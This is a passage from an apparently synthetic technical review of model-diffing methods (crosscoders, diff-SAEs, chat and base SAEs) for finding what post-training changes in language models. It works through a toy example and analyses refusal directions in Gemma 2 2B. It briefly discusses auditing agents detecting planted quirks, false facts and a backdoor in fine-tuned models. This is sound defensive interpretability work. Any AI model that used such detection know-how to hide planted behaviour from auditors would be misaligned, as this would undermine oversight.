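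*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' written responses. In one, a language model notes how two responses to the same prompt differ, and the researchers group these notes into general hypotheses. The other uses an SAE on a separate model that reads both sets of responses. The two methods produced about equally accurate hypotheses. The language model described behaviour in more general terms, such as "uses tables", while the SAE method picked out the characters that make up a table.

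This result is sometimes relevant to dictionary methods in general, but it does not bear on crosscoders or diff-SAEs, because the two methods tested did not use the internals of the models under comparison. It does show the limits of using responses alone. Neither method revealed that one of the models had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption rarely showed in the responses. Kempf and colleagues also examined the tokens on which two models disagree most, and found mainly formatting differences. The attribution procedure of Aranguri and colleagues starts from the same kind of token, so it may often lead to latents for style rather than for more important behaviour.

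Nobody has shown that a dictionary identifies a narrow change better than these methods, which take less compute. A dictionary can add a set of separate directions, each with its own activation strength on every token. A list of boosted tokens cannot show whether "cake" became more likely because of a new feature or because an old one fires more often.

### From planted changes to chat tuning

When researchers plant a change in a model, they can tell if a method has missed it. But how easily a method finds the change depends on how the model was trained to have it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally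 often.

Even so, the quirks were much easier to find in some models than in others, and no training method consistently produced the easiest quirks to find. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed a quirk into the model's normal post-training data instead of adding it afterwards, it was often harder to detect. Quirks were usually harder still to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's responses. A method's success rate on one set of planted models may therefore depend as much on how those models were trained as on the method. The team also tried SAEs, but obtained too little valid signal to include them in the main results.

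Ordinary chat tuning differs even more from the fine-tuning in these tests. ADL, which does well on narrow fine-tuning, found minimal traces or none after chat tuning. When a chat model had also learned false facts, the agent identified them about as well by comparing that model with the base model as by comparing it with the plain chat model. The narrow change therefore stood out among all the changes from post-training. But once the fine-tuning data contained as much unrelated text as false facts, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2 out of 5.

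The narrow fine-tuning may have helped the diff-SAE find the backdoor, because training on nothing but database queries leaves few other changes to compete for its latents. Chat tuning also changes tone, formatting, refusals and much else, so a rare change could be crowded out of a diff-SAE, as it can from a crosscoder. Of these dictionary tests, only the Gemma 2 2B comparison involves such a mixture, but the patching test barely detects rare changes.

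Planting a behaviour in a model also doesn't establish whether a feature is new, because researchers choose the behaviour but not how the model represents it. In Kassem and colleagues' tests, the latents with the highest relative decoder norms appeared specific to the fine-tuned model. But adding the direction of one of these latents to the original model's activations made that model endorse the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The direction could therefore already affect the original model's output, even though the model rejected the claim without steering.

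The complete list of true features is known only for synthetic activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken built theirs from 2,048 concepts, of which about 51 were exclusive to each model, so they could count exactly how many each crosscoder recovered. To imitate models with different architectures, they gave the second model its own randomly transformed coordinates, so a diff-SAE could not be tested on the same data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* identifies comparing models with different architectures as the main use of crosscoders that SAEs cannot match.

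## Why the methods disagree about the same change

In a synthetic example, the true change is known, so any disagreement must come from the methods. A model with only four features can produce most of the disagreements, and the results can be worked out by hand.

### Four changes to one small model

Suppose every feature of a base model has its own direction of length one, perpendicular to all the others. Post-training makes four changes:

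- A politeness feature fires on the same texts as before, but at strength 2 instead of 1.
- A danger feature used to fire at strength 1 on 90 tokens of crime fiction. It still does, but it now also fires at strength 1 on 10 tokens of harmful requests.
- A feature for questions about the model itself appears, with strength 1, along a direction the base model never used.
- A feature for lists keeps its strength and its texts, but its direction turns by 60 degrees, towards a direction that no other feature uses.

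Wherever one of these features makes the two models' activations differ, the difference has a length of exactly 1. The size of a change therefore can't explain why the methods disagree.

Suppose also that each dictionary has a latent for every feature of the model it was trained on, reconstructs that model's activations perfectly and does not depend on a random seed. The crosscoder uses BatchTopK and has room for every latent it needs. The values below are calculations for this example, not experimental results.

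| Method | Politeness (amplified) | Danger (repurposed) | Questions about itself (new) | Lists (turned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base SAE | Old latent, twice as strong | Old latent, new contexts | No latent, all of it in the error | Old latent at half strength, 75% of squared length in the error |
| Fine-tuned base SAE, cosine with old direction | 1 | 1 | About 0, if a spare latent moves there | 0.5 |
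| Matching by direction, cosine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Matching by firing, similarity | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| Chat SAE, ν | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Diff-SAE, ν | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Crosscoder, relative decoder norm | 0.75 | 0.5 and 1 (two latents) | 1 | 0.5 |

The methods disagree least about the new direction. Only the frozen base SAE cannot represent it, and every other method marks it as new. The methods give conflicting labels to the other three changes.

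### The repurposed feature

For the danger feature, the chat SAE gives a ratio of 0.9 and the diff-SAE gives 0, although both use the same formula. The results are compatible because the two latents fire on different sets of tokens. The chat SAE's latent fires on all 100 tokens, so its ratio averages 1 on the 90 in old contexts, where the base model also uses the direction, and 0 on the 10 in new contexts. The diff-SAE's latent fires only on those 10. The chat SAE's average depends on the mix of test texts. With 10 tokens of crime fiction and 40 of harmful requests, the same latent would have a ratio of 0.2 and look chat-specific.

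The crosscoder can represent this feature with a shared latent for crime fiction and a chat-only latent for harmful requests. If it used a single latent for both, the best base direction would have length 0.9, the relative decoder norm would be 0.55 and the feature would look shared. That would leave a squared error of 90 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² = 9 in the base model, which a chat-only latent for the 10 harmful-request tokens removes. If a new direction fired on 10 tokens, a latent for it would remove an error of 10. The reconstruction loss therefore favors a chat-only latent for a new use of an existing direction nearly as strongly as one for a new direction.

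Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw something similar in synthetic data. They drew the features of both models from a common pool and varied how often each feature was active in both models at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once appeared in the crosscoder as exclusive to one model, in similar numbers for each model. This could partly explain why their real crosscoders had almost as many base-only latents as chat-only ones.

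### The turned and amplified features

The crosscoder classes the list feature as shared because the relative decoder norm compares only the lengths of the two decoder vectors. Matching by direction and fine-tuning the base SAE both compare the angle between vectors, and at the usual cut-off of 0.7 they class the feature as changed. The full double test of Bricken and colleagues would not flag the feature unless it fires only on the new data.

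Such cases may be common among the shared latents of real crosscoders. In the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, 90% of shared latents have base and chat directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, but in their BatchTopK crosscoder only 61% do, which leaves about 24,000 that don't. Some of these differences may be noise from training, but a count of chat-only latents includes none of them.

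Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet whose directions in the base and fine-tuned models had a very low or negative correlation. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe such latents as "same features, used differently". In the feature drift hypothesis, however, different use means that a feature fires on different texts or at different strengths while its direction stays the same. The conclusion that post-training reuses old features can therefore mean different things in different papers.

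An L1 crosscoder might not class the list feature as shared, because latent decoupling can happen whatever the angle between the feature's directions in the base and chat models. The same change in direction could therefore appear as one shared feature, or as one feature lost and another gained.

The diff-SAE gives the list feature a ratio of −1, however far the feature has turned. Minder and colleagues excluded latents with negative base values from their crosscoder analysis because they suspected that these values were artefacts of interactions between latents. The L1 crosscoder had 47 such latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had none. In a diff-SAE, the same filter would remove every feature that had only turned.

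The chat SAE gives both the list feature and the politeness feature a ratio of 0.5. Neither counts as chat-specific with a cut-off of 0.3, but both do with a cut-off of 0.6. Raising the cut-off therefore changes what the test counts as well as how strict it is. The crosscoder puts the politeness feature at 0.75, outside all three of its classes, so a table of base-only, shared and chat-only latents would omit it.

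### A new combination of old directions

A fifth kind of change depends even more on the dictionary. In the earlier example, a chat model combines old directions for explosives, instructions and requests. When a user asks for help making explosives, the base model might activate only the explosives direction, while the chat model activates all three at strength 1.

A frozen base SAE represents this without error, with three old latents firing together. A researcher would conclude that the chat model has learned only a new use for two of them. Fine-tuning the SAE could leave all three directions unchanged.

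A chat SAE trained from scratch might also learn three latents or, if the combination is frequent, a single latent for their sum. The sum has a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each old direction, so matching would class it as new. If the chat model combined only two directions, the cosine would be 1/√2, or 0.71, and the latent would narrowly be classed as shared. The ratio ν for the three-way latent is one third, because the base model already has one of the three parts.

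The diff-SAE has to reconstruct only the two parts that the base model lacks. It could use one latent for their sum or one for each, and ν is 0 either way. A crosscoder could do the same with chat-only latents.

The same change can therefore produce zero, one or two new features, depending on how many latents are allowed to be active and how often the combination occurs in the training text. These counts conflict only if each latent is assumed to be a separate unit in the model. Adding the three directions to the activations separately and then together could test that assumption. If the combined effect is close to the sum of the separate effects, the later layers probably respond to the parts.

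### Refusal in Gemma 2 2B

Refusal is a useful real example because researchers have studied it in the same pair of models with a crosscoder, a diff-SAE and a frozen base SAE. Their conclusions seem to conflict, but the experiments also looked at different parts of the model and of the conversation.

| | Crosscoder | Diff-SAE | Frozen base SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Minder and colleagues | Aranguri and colleagues | Galichin and colleagues |
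| Layer | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| Part of the conversation | Mainly the user's message and the template | A word inside the response | The last template token before the response |
| Result | Five chat-only latents | One latent that favours the chat model's wording | 64 old latents that approximate a refusal direction |

Four of the five crosscoder latents respond to the user's message. One fires on requests for harmful instructions. Another fires on stereotypes, with a strength of 48 on a hostile remark about French people and zero on a question about building a bomb. A third, more general latent fires on all four sensitive prompts the team tried. The fifth fires after the model has refused, almost always on template tokens.

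The chat model also gives different reasons for refusing depending on the latent. When Minder and colleagues added the harmful-instructions latent to a question about making cheese, the model said it could not give instructions and mentioned safety. When they added the stereotype latent at five times the strength, it objected to stereotypes instead. In both cases, it then explained how to make cheese.

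The base directions of these five latents are 13% to 20% as long as the chat directions. In the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, their latent scaling ratios are between 0.06 and 0.25. The base model therefore makes little use of these directions on the tokens where the latents fire.

Galichin and colleagues argue that refusal reuses old features, which is compatible with the crosscoder result. They looked for base SAE latents that fire on harmful instructions in the chat model. Under their hypothesis, the same latents stay mostly inactive on those prompts in the base model. A crosscoder could represent this pattern with chat-only latents, as with the danger feature in the example.

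The diff-SAE result is compatible with both of these. Aranguri and colleagues showed that their direction changes the base model's choice of word, but did not show whether the base model ever used that direction. The direction may also have more to do with wording than with the decision to refuse.

The different numbers of latents are also compatible. Galichin and colleagues define the refusal direction as the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. If four perpendicular latents contribute equally to this difference, each has a cosine of 0.5 with it, so one refusal direction can combine several more specific latents. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, but adding any of them makes a model refuse more in much the same way. The figure of 64 is the largest number of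 latents Galichin and colleagues tried, not an estimate of how many features refusal involves.

### How much of the refusal direction is old

Galichin and colleagues approximated the chat model's refusal direction using two separate lists of base SAE latents, one made from the chat model's activations and one from the base model's. They kept the latents that fired more on harmful than on harmless instructions and gave them non-negative weights.

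| Latents used | Chosen on chat activations: cosine | Error | Chosen on base activations: cosine | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.912 | 0.12 | 0.987 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.811 | 0.31 | 0.902 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.738 | 0.34 | 0.882 |

The error is the share of the direction's squared length left unexplained, which for a least-squares fit is 1 minus the squared cosine. The 64 latents chosen on the chat model therefore explain 26% of the refusal direction's squared length and leave 74% unexplained.

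The 26% is well above chance. A fit to 64 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would explain at most about 64/2,304, or 3% (a cosine of 0.17). This baseline applies because the team chose the latents by when they fire, before fitting the weights. If they had searched the whole dictionary for the 64 latents that fit best, the baseline would be higher, since the best 64 of 65,536 random directions could explain about 40% (a cosine of 0.63).

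The gap between 0.51 and 0.34 is harder to interpret. The chat list has an advantage because it comes from the same kind of activations as the refusal direction. The chat model also received the instructions in its chat template, while the base model received them with only a line break between the instruction and the response. The two lists share only five latents, and some of the difference between them may come from the format. Giving the base model the chat template would show how much.

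At least three things could account for the unexplained 74%.

More old latents could explain some of the remaining error, which was still falling when the team stopped at 64 latents. Their method also leaves out latents that fire more on harmless instructions than on harmful ones, even though these contribute to the refusal direction with negative coefficients. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) studied refusal in the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and found that one of the three most important latents was of this kind. Its coefficient was −0.79, compared with 1.55 for the largest positive one.

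The dictionary may also lack latents for some old features. Galichin and colleagues trained their SAE on web text, which contains few requests to a chatbot. Kissane and colleagues trained four SAEs on Qwen, one for each combination of model (base or chat) and text (web text or conversations). The SAE trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with web text, and it had a latent closer to that direction, so the text mattered more than the model for this task. A large error from an SAE trained on web text is therefore weak evidence that a direction is new.

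The rest could be a new direction. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because a frozen base SAE would leave such a direction in the error. Galichin and colleagues found that removing their approximation of the refusal direction from the chat model's activations affected refusals about as much as removing the full direction. This is good evidence that the old features matter, but the unexplained part could still matter too, since different directions can have similar effects on refusal.

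Evidence from other models makes it more plausible that the refusal mechanism existed before chat tuning. Galichin and colleagues describe refusal as absent from base models, but *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat tuning strengthened a mechanism that was already there. If the same is true of Gemma 2 2B, chat tuning partly amplified an existing mechanism, as it did with the politeness feature. The evidence from LLaMA 1 7B suggested instead that refusal was new. Its training data predate ChatGPT, so it could not have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers. Whether refusal is new may therefore depend on how many chatbot conversations were in the pre-training data.

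The published results on Gemma 2 2B would contradict each other if they established both that the five crosscoder latents have directions the base model never used and that refusal consists entirely of directions it already used, but they establish neither.

### What each method counts

A statement such as "post-training added 100 features" has a different meaning for each method.

| Method | What its count of new or changed features includes |
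|---|---|
| Frozen base SAE | Old latents that fire differently, but no new directions |
| Fine-tuned base SAE | Latents that turned by more than a chosen angle, for any reason |
| Matching by direction | Chat latents with no similar base latent, including those missing because of the seed |
| Chat SAE with low ν | Latents whose directions the base model rarely uses on the same tokens |
| Diff-SAE with low ν | New directions and new uses of old ones, plus turned features if negative ratios count |
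| Crosscoder, chat-only latents | New directions and new uses that were worth a place in the dictionary |

The methods can also err in different ways. Matching will usually overcount new features unless researchers correct for differences between seeds, while a crosscoder may undercount them when its dictionary is crowded. A frozen base SAE will show no new directions, however many post-training added.

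Lindsey and colleagues leave open when it is more natural to describe a change with old abstractions rather than model-specific ones. They suspect that crosscoders are preferable when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computation. That seems reasonable, since longer fine-tuning is more likely to create directions that a base dictionary lacks.

### Pairs of methods that separate a new direction from a new use

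Combining a crosscoder with a diff-SAE does little to show that a direction is new. Both can mark the danger feature and the feature for questions about the model itself as chat-specific for the same reason, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

A chat SAE and a diff-SAE complement each other better. In the example, the two ratios together identify every change:

| Change | ν in the chat SAE | ν in the diff-SAE |
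|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repurposed | 0.9 | 0 |
| New direction | 0 | 0 |
| Turned | 0.5 | −1 |

Researchers would first have to match the latents in the two dictionaries that represent the same feature. For a feature whose direction turned, they would need to compare when the latents fire, because the difference between the old and new directions has a cosine of only 0.5 with the new direction. The test would also fail if the chat SAE learned a separate latent for harmful requests, because that latent would have a ratio near 0 in both dictionaries and look like a new direction.

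Using matching by direction and matching by firing together also helps identify what changed. A close match in direction with little overlap in firing suggests a new use, while high overlap in firing with a poor match in direction suggests that the feature has turned. A latent that fails both tests may have a new direction, but only if such failures are far more common than between two SAEs trained on the same model. In the example, the danger feature would pass both tests because only a tenth of its uses are new.

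The most direct way to combine methods is to find candidate directions with a crosscoder or diff-SAE, then check whether a base SAE has a latent that points the same way and fires on other texts. If it does, the base model already had the direction. If not, the direction may be new or the base SAE may have missed it, so the base SAE should be trained on conversations as well as web text.

Researchers can also skip the second dictionary and project the base model's activations onto each candidate direction. They would need to read the texts with the largest projections instead of relying on the average. If the base model used a direction at strength 10 on one token in 10,000, the average projection would rise by only 0.001.

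Much of the material for this test already exists for refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Minder and colleagues have the directions of the five chat-only latents, and *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes a base SAE trained on a mixture of pre-training text and conversations. If that SAE covers the same layer, comparing the five directions with its latents would take very little computation.
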